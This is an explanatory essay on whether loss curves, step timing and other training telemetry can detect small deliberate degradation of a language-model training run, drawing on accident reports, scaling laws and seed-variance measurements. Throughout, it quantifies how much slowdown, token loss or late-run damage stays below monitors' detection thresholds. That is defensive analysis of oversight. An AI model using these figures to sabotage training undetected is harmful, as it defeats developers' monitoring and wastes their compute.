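# Whether loss curves and training telemetry reveal a small deliberate degradation

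## What a training run records and what counts as a small degradation

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Training improves its predictions by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using large amounts of text. A training run can use thousands of processors for months. Throughout the run, software records how well the model predicts, how large each correction to the weights is, and how long each step takes. These records are the run's telemetry. The best known is the loss curve, which plots the model's prediction error over time.

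People who can alter the code, data or machines behind a training run can make the model worse on purpose. ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with its model training. A crude change would wreck the run and everyone would notice, but a small one might leave a model that learns a little more slowly, answers a little worse, or goes wrong in a single respect. Whether telemetry exposes the change depends on its size and on how much runs that nobody has tampered with differ from one another.

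### One step and its entries in the log

Training repeats one short cycle. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the making of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. The plan called for about three million repetitions.

A step begins with a batch, a sample of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass the model reads the batch and assigns, at each position, a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is its average surprise at the tokens that did come next:

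$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token and $N$ is the number of tokens. A lower loss is better. The unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm. A loss of 2.07 nats corresponds to about the same average uncertainty as a uniform choice among eight tokens.

The backward pass calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These numbers together form the gradient $g$, and its length, $\lVert g\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$, is the gradient norm. A single unusual batch can produce a very large gradient, so most recipes include clipping. When the norm exceeds a limit $c$, the software multiplies the gradient by $c/\lVert g\rVert$, which shortens it without changing its direction. The optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights, with the learning rate scaling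 the update, and the process repeats with the next batch.

The log covers most parts of the cycle. NVIDIA's *Logging and Monitoring* describes a framework that logs a summary line at regular intervals with the batch size, average loss, learning rate and time per step. The gradient norm, the norm of the weights and the energy each processor uses appear only if someone turns them on. Engineers can also log the gradient norm of every layer, or statistics on individual arrays of numbers inside the model, but NVIDIA warns that such statistics take substantial resources to collect for large models and advises collecting them at intervals and from selected layers. A typical log therefore contains a few averages over the whole model and the whole batch, and little about any one part of the model or batch.

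Training loss is noisy because every batch is different. Validation loss is steadier because engineers measure it on a fixed set of text kept out of training, but they measure it less often. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a healthy training run of a Portuguese-language model. Its training loss fell from 11.41 to 2.48 nats, and its validation loss, measured every 1,000 steps, reached 2.07. The gradient norm stayed near 0.10 for most of the run but jumped a handful of times, once to 24.5. Each jump came with a brief spike in the loss, and training recovered within a step or two. An alarm that stopped training at a hundredfold rise in the gradient norm would therefore have stopped a healthy run.

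Engineers also periodically test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, on questions in mathematics, code or general knowledge. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss and accuracy are noisy and measured periodically, so engineers who rely on them catch faults late or miss them, and also react to meaningless fluctuations.

### Three kinds of harm

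One way a degradation can waste computing power is by making each training step take longer. Within hours of the launch of SmolLM3, its throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, fell steeply. A shared storage system had run low on space and was evicting parts of the training data, so the processors sat idle while the data was reloaded. A slowdown like this is the easiest harm to see because normal throughput varies so little. Hugging Face expected between 13,500 and 14,000 tokens per second for the whole run.

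A degradation may also make the model learn less from each step, which is much harder to see. A later fault in the same project gave identical seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) to processors that each held a different part of a layer, so the starting weights of those parts were correlated when they should have been independent. The loss fell and looked fine. Two days in, at about one trillion tokens, the new model scored lower on evaluations than SmolLM2, an older model little more than half its size, had at the same point in training. The team could make this comparison only because it had kept SmolLM2's checkpoints and scores.

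A general loss of capability means the finished model is worse across the board. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, came close to such a loss. To reduce communication between processors, its software kept a separate copy of certain small layers on each of several processors, and these copies should have stayed identical. Jiang and colleagues recount that a bug applied gradient clipping to only one of the copies, and they drifted apart for ten days while loss and accuracy looked normal. The damage would have come at the end, when someone merged the copies into one file. In a small reproduction of the bug, merging raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and 3.1% after 4,000.

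There is no sharp line between wasted compute and lost capability, because a team with a fixed budget cannot pay for extra training to recover the lost learning and ends up with a weaker model. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training because the model would otherwise probably have performed like its predecessor while costing almost twice as much to train.

A targeted change affects particular inputs or one narrow skill and leaves average performance almost unchanged. While turning SmolLM3 into an assistant, engineers found that it ignored system messages, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. The evaluations had looked acceptable, and the team noticed the fault only when they asked the model to talk like a pirate. They traced it to the way they had formatted the training examples. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of Amazon's system for checking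 training software, describes an even narrower case. One framework left the token that ends a reply out of the loss calculation for a model called GLM-5.3-Flash, so the model was not learning to stop. The omission could not show up in the training loss, because the loss no longer included that token.

Each kind of harm has its own natural unit. Wasted compute is measured as a percentage of the budget, lost general capability in nats of loss or points on an evaluation, and a targeted change by how often the model misbehaves on the inputs concerned. A statement that a run is "within 1% of normal" therefore means little unless it specifies which quantity the 1% refers to.

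### Detection as a statistical test

Once the harm has a unit, detecting it becomes a hypothesis test. An investigator compares a run with what an honest run would have produced and flags it if the gap exceeds a threshold. The investigator may flag an honest run (a false alarm) or pass a tampered one (a missed detection). Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed detections more common. The test's power is the probability that it flags a tampered run when the true effect has a given size.

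Suppose honest runs of some recipe end at a validation loss of 2.000 nats on average, and the suspect run ends at 2.010. On a chart 20 centimetres tall that covers a fall like that of *Manacá-1B*, the difference is a fifth of a millimetre, so the curve looks normal. Whether the difference is suspicious depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of final losses among honest runs. If $\sigma$ is 0.002 nats, the suspect run is five standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one honest run in a million would end that high. If $\sigma$ is 0.02 nats, about 31% of honest runs would end at least that high, so the result is not evidence of degradation.

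The same arithmetic gives the smallest change worth looking for. Assume that honest results follow a bell curve with a known average. A threshold of $1.645\sigma$ above that average gives a 5% false-alarm rate. For a tampered run to land above the threshold 80% of the time, its true shift must be

$$\delta = (1.645 + 0.842)\,\sigma \approx 2.5\,\sigma$$

This $\delta$ is the minimum detectable effect, which is 0.005 nats in the first case and 0.05 in the second. If the investigator has a single honest run for comparison instead of a known average, the minimum detectable effect rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to about $3.5\sigma$, because that run varies too. Even this assumes that $\sigma$ is known, and nobody has measured it directly for a recipe that a company runs once at full scale.

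Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, a run that nobody has tampered with sets off at least one alarm 64% of the time. A team that watches many curves for months has to set stricter thresholds on each, which lets larger changes go undetected.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *TTrace* that developers usually compare loss and gradient-norm curves by eye and, lacking a better guideline, treat a gap of a few percent as suspicious. In one real bug that the paper reproduces, the loss took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to drift 3% from that of a correct run. Wen and colleagues found a fault in which a restarted run failed to restore one of the optimizer's counters. Its loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most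 0.02%. When fault-free runs agree that closely, a 3% threshold can miss a fault that shifts the loss by a hundred times the noise.

A loss curve can have a normal shape even when the run contains a gross error. Wen and colleagues describe a run that loaded some of its starting weights the wrong way round and began at a loss of 17.08 nats, instead of the 1.48 that a correct start gives. The loss then fell, and the run passed checks that tested only whether training was stable.

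A sounder procedure is to measure the spread between clean runs first, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *TrainSDC*. They trained two small models several times without faults before injecting any. The largest gap in final loss between clean runs was 0.0005 nats for one model and 0.0004 for the other. At individual steps, the gap could reach 0.009 and 0.003 nats respectively, so a deviation that would be alarming at the end of training could be normal in the middle. These gaps come from small nondeterministic differences in computation, and different seeds would add to them. The largest gap among a limited number of runs is also a rougher measure than a standard deviation, because it has no stated false-alarm rate.

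Their experiment also suggests that the size of a loss spike is an unreliable measure of damage. Faults in some parts of the computation raised the loss sharply, but the effect faded. Faults in one part of the attention mechanism, which controls how strongly each token is influenced by the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest gap at the end.

### Why most of the evidence comes from accidents

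Companies have published very little about deliberate degradation, and almost nothing that includes logs. Accidents are far better documented, and many of them act through the same code, data and hardware that a saboteur would have to use. The most useful accidents to study are silent faults, which are wrong computations that raise no error. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found across five models, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those were in runs that had passed a check on the whole run. That check was lenient, as the run that began at 17.08 nats shows, so the count is more informative about weak tests than about what the best test could detect.

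Accidents are an imperfect guide to sabotage. A person who knows the alarm thresholds can stay below them, so detection rates for accidents probably overstate how often sabotage would be caught. However, accidents aren't chosen to be harmful either, so some of those that go undetected do little damage. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained identical models on faulty and healthy machines side by side. During pretraining, the main phase of training on general text, the loss curves were almost indistinguishable while the weights drifted apart. When they then trained existing models further on question answering, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one did. Much of what the loss failed to show was therefore not damage. A saboteur who wants a general loss of capability has to do real damage, which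 has to appear in some average eventually.

The second problem is that we know only about the faults that somebody found. Ma and colleagues studied fifteen machines that had already failed a cloud provider's tests. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors for *Training with Confidence*, all of which developers had noticed, diagnosed and written up. Neither set includes faults that slightly weakened a model without drawing attention, which are the ones that matter most here.

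It is hard to say how common such faults are. ByteDance ran continuous checks on its training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent hardware corruption from those checks, most of which had not triggered the training software's own alarms. That is roughly one every eight days for a job on 10,000 processors, often enough that an odd reading in a large run may well have an innocent cause. The paper also reports that offline diagnostic tests catch about 70% of faulty processors. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also studied ByteDance's machines, found that standard tests miss over 60%. The tests may well differ, which would explain part of the disagreement. Both figures, however, can include only the faulty processors that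 some other method eventually exposed, so the true miss rates could be higher.

Controlled experiments avoid the second problem. Xia and colleagues flipped bits in 100,000 values at 1% of training steps, in places they had picked, and could measure the damage whether or not it showed in the loss at the time. However, they chose the values and bits at random, and their models had fewer than 140 million weights, so the first problem remains.

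## How much lost compute changes training speed and loss

A degradation that wastes computing power either makes each training step take longer or makes each step improve the model less. SmolLM3's training had both problems, first slower steps when its storage system stalled and later less useful steps because its starting weights were correlated. If the steps are only slower, the model still goes through the same sequence of weights, so its loss after a given number of tokens matches an honest run's and only the timing shows the degradation. If the steps are less useful, the timing looks normal and the loss is slightly too high.

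ByteDance's engineers use this distinction when they change code mid-run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 1,000 processors whose restarts split it into 28 runs in ten days. After a change meant only to increase speed, the engineers may go back several steps, repeat them, and check that the losses match bit for bit. This check would catch a change that altered what the model learned, but not one that only slowed training.

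### When each step takes longer

Step time is the time from one weight update to the next. Utilization compares it with what the hardware could achieve. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a model with $N$ weights, a batch of $B$ tokens and $n$ processors that can each do $F$ operations per second at best, a step time of $t$ seconds gives a utilization of

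$$U = \frac{6NB}{nFt}$$

Within one run, usually only $t$ changes, so utilization gives no information beyond step time. It is useful for comparing runs that differ in model size or number of machines. It differs from a processor's own utilization reading, which measures how busy the processor is. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's monitoring system, reports that better settings for the CPUs that supply the GPUs with work could raise training speed by up to 15% while the GPUs' own utilization readings stayed the same.

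The processors in a large run exchange results at every step, so they all wait for the slowest one, called a straggler. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, measured the slowdown in 3,079 pretraining jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs. They used the recorded timings to simulate how long each job would have taken if all operations of the same type had run at the same speed. Compared with these simulations, 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower, and stragglers wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. About one job in a hundred wasted 45% or more of its GPU-hours.

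Most of these slowdowns were steady. In the slow jobs, nine steps in ten were at most 6% slower than the job's own average. Noise of that size is easy to average away. If step times varied independently with a standard deviation of 6%, the mean of 1,000 steps would be uncertain by only 0.2%, and 1,000 steps at ten seconds each take less than three hours. A 1% slowdown that began in the middle of a run would then be detectable the same day. Real step times aren't fully independent, because a congested network can slow many consecutive steps, but a team that logs every step can still detect a small change in speed. Some teams don't keep such logs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 GPUs, describes operators who noticed slow machines only when they compared speeds across sessions, because they had no throughput record for each step.

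It is much harder to know how fast a run should have been from the start. Liu and colleagues report that step time varied by 20% from one run to another before they began to monitor machines and remove the bad ones, and by 1% afterwards. If those figures are standard deviations, the smallest slowdown detectable under the $2.5\sigma$ rule was 50% before these changes and 2.5% after them. The changes also cut the average step from 17 seconds to 10, so the cluster had been running much more slowly than it could, without any sabotage.

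Code also gets faster during a run. Wan and colleagues followed two production jobs whose utilization rose by factors of 1.25 and 1.58 as engineers improved the software. The first versions wasted 20% and 37% of their time compared with the final versions. A deliberate slowdown of a few percent in new code would be hard to distinguish from ordinary inefficiency, and a later improvement could hide it completely.

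Automatic detectors mostly look for changes over time or for machines that differ from their neighbours. *GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for shifts in step time and ignores those below 10% as jitter. It agreed with human inspection on 498 of 499 test jobs. Wu, Wang and colleagues also examined 27 large jobs on a shared cluster by hand and found that 16 had slowed down, for 72 minutes on average, mostly because of network congestion. The average delay was 35%. Lin and colleagues object that the analysis in *Falcon* (2024), the preprint of this paper, overlooks slowdowns that affect most steps, which were the more common type in Lin's data. The clusters also differed, since ByteDance's was dedicated to training and had spare bandwidth. But the objection is sound for any method that needs to compare speeds before and after a slowdown begins.

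Lin and colleagues' method has a related limitation. It takes the ideal speed from the job itself, so a fault that slows every part of the work equally also lowers the ideal speed, and the simulation shows no waste. Amazon's system compares each machine with others in the same job, so it would also miss a uniform slowdown.

Operators also set their thresholds well above what they could measure, because interrupting a large run is expensive. Amazon's system waits until the next checkpoint to replace a machine that causes a sustained slowdown of about 10%, and restarts the job at once only at 20% or more. The system also wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy machines and missed 7.8% of degraded ones. One network fault at Amazon raised the step time from 8.4 to 8.7 seconds, which is below both thresholds but would add more than three days to a 100-day run. Standard tests can miss such a fault because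 the communication software reroutes traffic around a broken adapter.

At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted 442 incidents of falling utilization among 778,135 training jobs of all sizes over three months. Lin and colleagues found a much larger share of large jobs, 42.5%, to be slow. The two sets of jobs are too different to compare directly, but the gap suggests that a job that is slow from the start rarely counts as an incident.

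Even a clear slowdown is weak evidence of tampering. Faulty machines explained most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slow jobs that Lin and colleagues analysed, although those few jobs ran about three times slower than they should have. More often, the work was unevenly divided. In 39.3% of jobs, most of the delay came from the group of processors that held the model's last layers, which also had to calculate the loss. Another common cause was Python's garbage collection, which frees unused memory. Its pauses grew longer as a job went on, so training gradually slowed. At ByteDance, a diagnostic tool once slowed a training run by removing a lock on the processors' clock speed.

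Knowing which machines slowed down can help narrow the cause. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a system that times computation and communication separately. If many independent groups of machines slow down together and no single machine accounts for it, the system reports a software problem or contention across the cluster. Either tampered code or an accidental bug would produce this pattern if it ran on every machine.

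### When each step improves the model less

If step time is normal but training is less effective, the investigator has to convert wasted compute into loss. The usual tool is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or compute. Its simplest form is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-g}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, and $A$ and $g$ are fitted constants. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes according to the formula. Differentiating with respect to the logarithm of compute gives

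$$\frac{dL}{d(\ln C)} = -gAC^{-g} = -g\,(L-E)$$

Losing a small fraction $f$ of compute therefore raises the loss by about $fg(L-E)$. For larger $f$, the exact increase is $(L-E)\left[(1-f)^{-g}-1\right]$.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted such a law for a European project that builds open language models. They trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion weights on up to 300 billion tokens, tried many learning rates and batch sizes, and used the best result for each combination of model size and data. For the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can buy, they obtained

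$$L(C) = 1.030 + 60.894\,C^{-0.084}$$

Training a model with 1.7 billion weights on 80 billion tokens takes about $8.2\times10^{20}$ operations. At that scale the formula gives a loss of 2.10 nats, of which 1.07 is reducible, so the slope is $0.084 \times 1.07 \approx 0.09$ nats. The table compares the effect of lost compute at this scale with its effect in a run of $10^{25}$ operations, where the predicted loss is 1.51 nats and the slope is about 0.04.

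| Compute lost | Added loss at $8.2\times10^{20}$ operations | Added loss at $10^{25}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0009 nats | 0.0004 nats |
| 5% | 0.0046 nats | 0.0021 nats |
| 10% | 0.0095 nats | 0.0043 nats |

These numbers are small. Even in the smaller run, losing a tenth of the compute raises the final loss by about as much as the gap that took up a fifth of a millimetre on the chart described earlier. Losing the same share in the larger run costs far more money but raises the loss less than half as much, because less reducible loss remains.

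The right-hand column is only a rough guide. A run with the study's largest model and its longest training would use about $3\times10^{21}$ operations, and $10^{25}$ is more than 3,000 times that. Ajroldi and colleagues found that such laws can extrapolate over roughly a factor of ten, and they consider it unclear whether the laws hold much further. The slope at large scale also depends heavily on $E$, which has a standard error of 0.087 nats, or 18% of the reducible loss the formula predicts at $10^{25}$ operations.

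The conversion can also be reversed to give the share of compute that could be lost before a test of the final loss could reliably detect it. If the minimum detectable effect is 0.005 nats, the smaller of the two values worked out earlier, that share is 5% in the smaller run and about 12% in the larger one. If it is 0.05 nats, the shares are 42% and 69%. Which value is realistic depends on how much honest runs vary.

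### Lost tokens and lost compute

A fault in a run that has already started doesn't change the number of weights. It is usually closer to a loss of training tokens, as if the model had read less text than the log shows. Ajroldi and colleagues also fitted a formula that treats the number of weights $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ separately:

$$L(N,D) = 1.03 + \left(23{,}430\,N^{-0.491} + 4{,}630\,D^{-0.3496}\right)^{0.4105}$$

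For any amount of compute, some combination of the number of weights $N$ and training tokens $D$ gives the lowest loss. At this optimum, moving a little compute from weights to tokens barely changes the loss, so 1% fewer tokens must raise it about as much as 1% fewer weights. Compute is approximately $6ND$, so either cut removes 1% of it. Losing 1% of the tokens therefore raises the loss about as much as losing 1% of the compute, however that cut is split between weights and tokens.

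Under the fitted formula, the optimum for $8.2\times10^{20}$ operations is about 2.4 billion weights and 56 billion tokens. Losing 1% of the tokens at that point raises the loss by 0.00096 nats. The model with 1.7 billion weights and 80 billion tokens uses slightly more data than is optimal, and losing 1% of its tokens raises the loss by 0.00084 nats. If the same model trained on 300 billion tokens, the increase would be 0.00060 nats. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal because small models cost less to run. Sabotage that wastes tokens does less damage to such models and is harder to see in their loss.

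Some faults are more like losing weights, for example when part of a model learns almost nothing. In the model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 80 billion tokens, losing the use of 1% of the weights would raise the loss by about 0.0011 nats, somewhat more than losing 1% of the tokens would.

If a run has a fixed deadline and every step takes 10% longer, it completes 9.1% fewer steps. By the same formula, this adds about 0.008 nats to this model's final loss. The loss at each token count is still normal, so the investigator would find the cause in the timing records and the smaller total number of tokens.

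These formulas predict differences in loss better than absolute loss. For the model with 1.7 billion weights and 80 billion tokens, the formula with separate weights and tokens predicts 2.18 nats with the published coefficients, while the one based on compute alone predicts 2.10. That gap is about eight times the increase in loss from losing a tenth of the compute. Yet at the compute-optimal point the two slopes, 0.096 and 0.090, differ by only about 7%. An investigator can reasonably use either formula to estimate how much a 5% cut in compute would raise the loss, but neither predicts absolute loss accurately enough to show from a single final loss that 5% is missing.

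### How the timing of a fault changes the curve

Faults that waste the same number of tokens can produce very different loss curves. The next table shows three faults in the run with 1.7 billion weights and 80 billion tokens, and how far each puts the loss from that of an honest run at the same point in training. Each fault wastes 0.8 billion tokens, 1% of the total. The gaps are calculated from the formula for weights and tokens.

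| Fault | Gap at 10 billion tokens | Gap at 40 billion | Gap at 80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of every step wasted throughout | 0.0014 nats | 0.0010 nats | 0.0008 nats |
| No learning from 9.2 to 10 billion tokens | 0.0113 nats | 0.0020 nats | 0.0008 nats |
| 5% of every step wasted after 64 billion tokens | 0 | 0 | 0.0008 nats |

The figures are approximate because Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the formula to the losses of completed runs, and a run still in progress has a higher loss at the same number of tokens.

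A constant fault leaves no visible break in the loss curve. If a fraction $f$ of every step is wasted, the model after $D$ tokens has the same loss as an unaffected model after $(1-f)D$ tokens. On a logarithmic token axis, this shifts the whole curve right by the same small distance without changing its shape. Because the fault affects every part of the run, detecting it requires a comparison with another run or a prediction. The gap in nats is largest early in training, when the curve is steepest, so there is no need to wait until the end of training to compare the run with a clean one.

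A brief interruption is easiest to see just after it happens. In the table, the gap is 0.0113 nats when learning resumes and less than a tenth of that by the end, because the 0.8 billion missed tokens become a smaller share of the total. An investigator who has only the final loss is therefore missing most of the evidence. This calculation assumes that the model only stops learning during the interruption. A fault that damages the weights can behave differently, as the attention faults in Xia and colleagues' experiments did.

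With a late fault, the loss curve matches that of a run without the fault up to 64 billion tokens and then falls slightly too slowly. The investigator can use the earlier part of the run as a reference, which is impossible with a constant fault, but has little time to collect evidence.

A small bend is also hard to detect at the end of training. In Ajroldi and colleagues' runs, the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up and then fell over the last 20% of the tokens, which produced a further drop in the loss. This drop was generally larger for bigger models, higher learning rates and smaller batches, and it tended to grow with the length of training. A fault that began when the learning rate started to fall could make the drop a little smaller, and the investigator would need a run with nearly the same settings to know how large it should have been. Counting lost tokens may also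 understate the harm, because the loss falls unusually fast in this phase and each token probably matters more than the formula assumes.

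## How much loss varies between identical runs

Training the 1.7-billion-weight model with a tenth less compute raises its loss by roughly 0.01 nats. Whether an investigator can see a rise of that size depends on $\sigma$, the spread of final loss among honest runs. Measured values of $\sigma$ for small models range from 0.0002 to 0.011 nats.

### Where the variation comes from

One seed sets a run's starting weights, and another sets the order in which the model reads the training text. To measure the effect of the starting weights, researchers train several models with different starting weights but the same data order, then take the standard deviation of their final losses. They measure the effect of data order in the same way, by keeping the starting weights the same and changing the order.

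In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much loss varies with the starting weights and with the data order. Their models had 300 million weights and read the same 200 million tokens 16 times. Across five runs, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 nats when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. The hardware repeated calculations bit for bit, so the seeds were the only source of randomness.

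Many runs lack that guarantee. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A GPU splits long sums among many small processing units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary. Researchers can measure this effect by repeating a run with both seeds fixed. Li, Fan and Li (2026) repeated eight runs this way in *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, a paper on optimizers, using models of 125 to 720 million weights and 17 to 49 billion tokens. The final losses of the repeats differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.0029 nats. The eight gaps imply a standard deviation of about 0.0009 nats, but this estimate is rough because one pair accounts for more than two thirds of the variance. The paper does not identify the cause of the gaps, but rounding is the most likely one.

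The validation set adds its own error, which researchers can estimate from a single run. Validation loss is an average over a sample of text, so a different sample would give a different average. If the losses of individual sequences have standard deviation $s_x$, the average over $n$ sequences has a standard error of $s_x/\sqrt{n}$. Ajroldi and colleagues used 204,800 sequences and found a standard error of 0.00063 nats for a model with 50 million weights. Kim's team used only 1,024 sequences of the same length. With that few, the 50-million-weight model would have a standard error of about 0.009 nats, more than the whole spread in loss between Kim's seeds.

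Most of this error cancels when two runs use the same validation text, because a passage that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The error remains when an investigator compares losses measured on different texts.

### Why a tiny change can be enough

If starting weights and data order had independent effects, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0076^2+0.0072^2}\approx 0.0105$ nats. Kim's team measured 0.0082, not much more than from changing either alone.

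Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that very different sources of randomness produced similar variation among trained networks. To explain this, they made training deterministic and changed one randomly chosen weight in each network by a tiny amount. The resulting differences in final loss were about 18 million times as large as the initial change. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so a small difference in the weights changes the next update, which can widen the difference. Summers and Dinneen concluded that any change to the weights, however small, will produce at least this much variation.

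Kim's team considers its measurements consistent with the finding, in that work and in Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), that a little instability is enough to cause most of the variance in final loss. The measurements do agree with this finding, but only weakly support it. A standard deviation estimated from five runs has an uncertainty of roughly 35%, so they can't rule out the 0.0105 that independent effects would give.

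Other results suggest the claim is too strong for language model loss. If rounding alone produced nearly the full spread, repeats with the same seed would differ about as much as runs with different seeds. But the repeats in Li and colleagues' paper imply a standard deviation of only 0.0009 nats, and the fault-free runs in Xia and colleagues' *TrainSDC* ended within 0.0005 nats of each other. Neither team measured the spread between seeds for the same recipe, so the comparison is indirect.

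Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared runs more directly in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, using a model with 124 million weights. The loss curves of two runs differed by an average of 0.0111 nats when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0162 nats when only the data order changed. The team then kept the starting weights and data order fixed, but changed the learning rate and the size of the weights together so that their ratio followed the same schedule. This disturbed the weights far more than rounding would, but the curves differed from the original by only 0.0018 to 0.0026 nats on average.

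Timing may explain part of the difference. The runs with matched ratios were identical during warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, and separated only afterwards. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small perturbations reliably drive runs apart during an initial chaotic phase, but that the effect weakens rapidly as training continues. They measured how far apart the networks' weights and internal representations were, but two networks can differ greatly in both and still have nearly the same loss.

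An investigator should therefore measure $\sigma$ using runs that differ in the same ways as the runs under comparison. If the suspect run had a new seed, a $\sigma$ measured from repeats with one seed is probably too small and will cause false alarms.

### Measured spreads

Repeated runs are expensive, so many researchers skip them. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed training, reports one run per setting for this reason. It also rounds its losses to the nearest 0.01, which is about as large as the effect of losing a tenth of the compute. The paper cites GASLoC, a study that used four seeds, for an idea of the noise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) covers a larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, and repeats each of four settings on three separately drawn samples of text. The table lists the measurements.

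| Source | Model and training text | What differed | Variation in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 300M weights, 200M tokens read 16 times | Starting weights (5 runs) | SD 0.0076 |
| Kim and colleagues | Same | Data order (5 runs) | SD 0.0072 |
| Kim and colleagues | Same | Both (5 runs) | SD 0.0082 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50M weights, 6B tokens | Both (5 runs) | SD 0.0027 |
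| GASLoC, cited in *SPICE* | 134M weights | Seed (4 runs) | SD at most 0.011 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5B weights, 1B tokens read 12 to 20 times | Sample of text (3 runs per setting) | SD 0.0002 to 0.0032 |
| Li and colleagues | 125M to 720M weights, 17B to 49B tokens | Neither seed (8 pairs) | Gap 0.0001 to 0.0029 |
| Liu, Zheng and colleagues | 124M weights | Starting weights | Mean gap between curves 0.011 |
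| Liu, Zheng and colleagues | Same | Data order | Mean gap between curves 0.016 |

The last two rows are averages over most of training, while the others describe its end, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Among the final losses, model size predicts the spread poorly. Kim's models had six times as many weights as Ajroldi's, but their final losses varied three times as much.

The spread in loss between seeds depends on the training settings. Ajroldi's team found that it was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, it differed fifteenfold between settings and was largest for the biggest batch, which also had the highest learning rate. Three runs give only a crude standard deviation, but the difference is large enough that an investigator shouldn't use a $\sigma$ measured with another recipe.

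A standard deviation is also a poor guide to rare, extreme results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) looked for such results in fifty runs on a text collection of about 300 billion tokens, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Training was mostly very consistent. Only two runs, both with 410 million weights, had final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. That alone would prove little, since one or two of fifty ordinary runs would fall that far from the average on any single test by chance. However, these were also the only two runs whose loss had spiked during training.

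Two of the ten seeds at one model size were bad, so a normal distribution may underestimate how often bad seeds occur. An honest run with an unlucky seed can look sabotaged. An unlucky run among the clean runs used to estimate $\sigma$ inflates the estimate and makes real sabotage harder to detect.

Much less is public about large models. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluation, presents ways to measure seed noise and data-order noise but describes them as too compute-intensive at large scale. For *Straight to Zero* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1.7 billion weights and used the same seed when comparing learning-rate schedules. They note that results at their scale were very consistent across seeds.

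*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports on models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was relatively stable across seeds, but scores on many benchmarks varied widely. van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights, trained on 210 billion tokens with different seeds, whose makers had not released the checkpoints. Even those runs used less than a hundredth of the compute of a $10^{25}$-operation run.

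### The smallest detectable change in final loss

Suppose an investigator has one suspect run and five clean runs of the same recipe, all with different seeds. The five clean runs have a standard deviation of $s = 0.0027$ nats, as in Ajroldi's experiment. The suspect run varies by $s$ and the average of the clean runs by $s/\sqrt{5}$, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1+1/5}$. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the minimum detectable effect is

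$$\delta = (1.645+0.842)\times 0.0027\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.0074\ \text{nats}$$

This treats $s$ as the exact value of $\sigma$, but five runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. Using Student's t-distribution to account for that uncertainty raises the threshold and gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.009 nats.

Under the fitted formula for weights and tokens, this small model's loss rises by about 0.09 nats for each unit drop in the natural logarithm of its token count. An increase of 0.0074 nats is therefore equivalent to losing about 8% of the tokens, and an increase of 0.009 nats to losing 9% to 10%. If a different learning rate or batch size tripled the spread between runs, the test would miss any degradation equivalent to losing much less than a quarter of the tokens.

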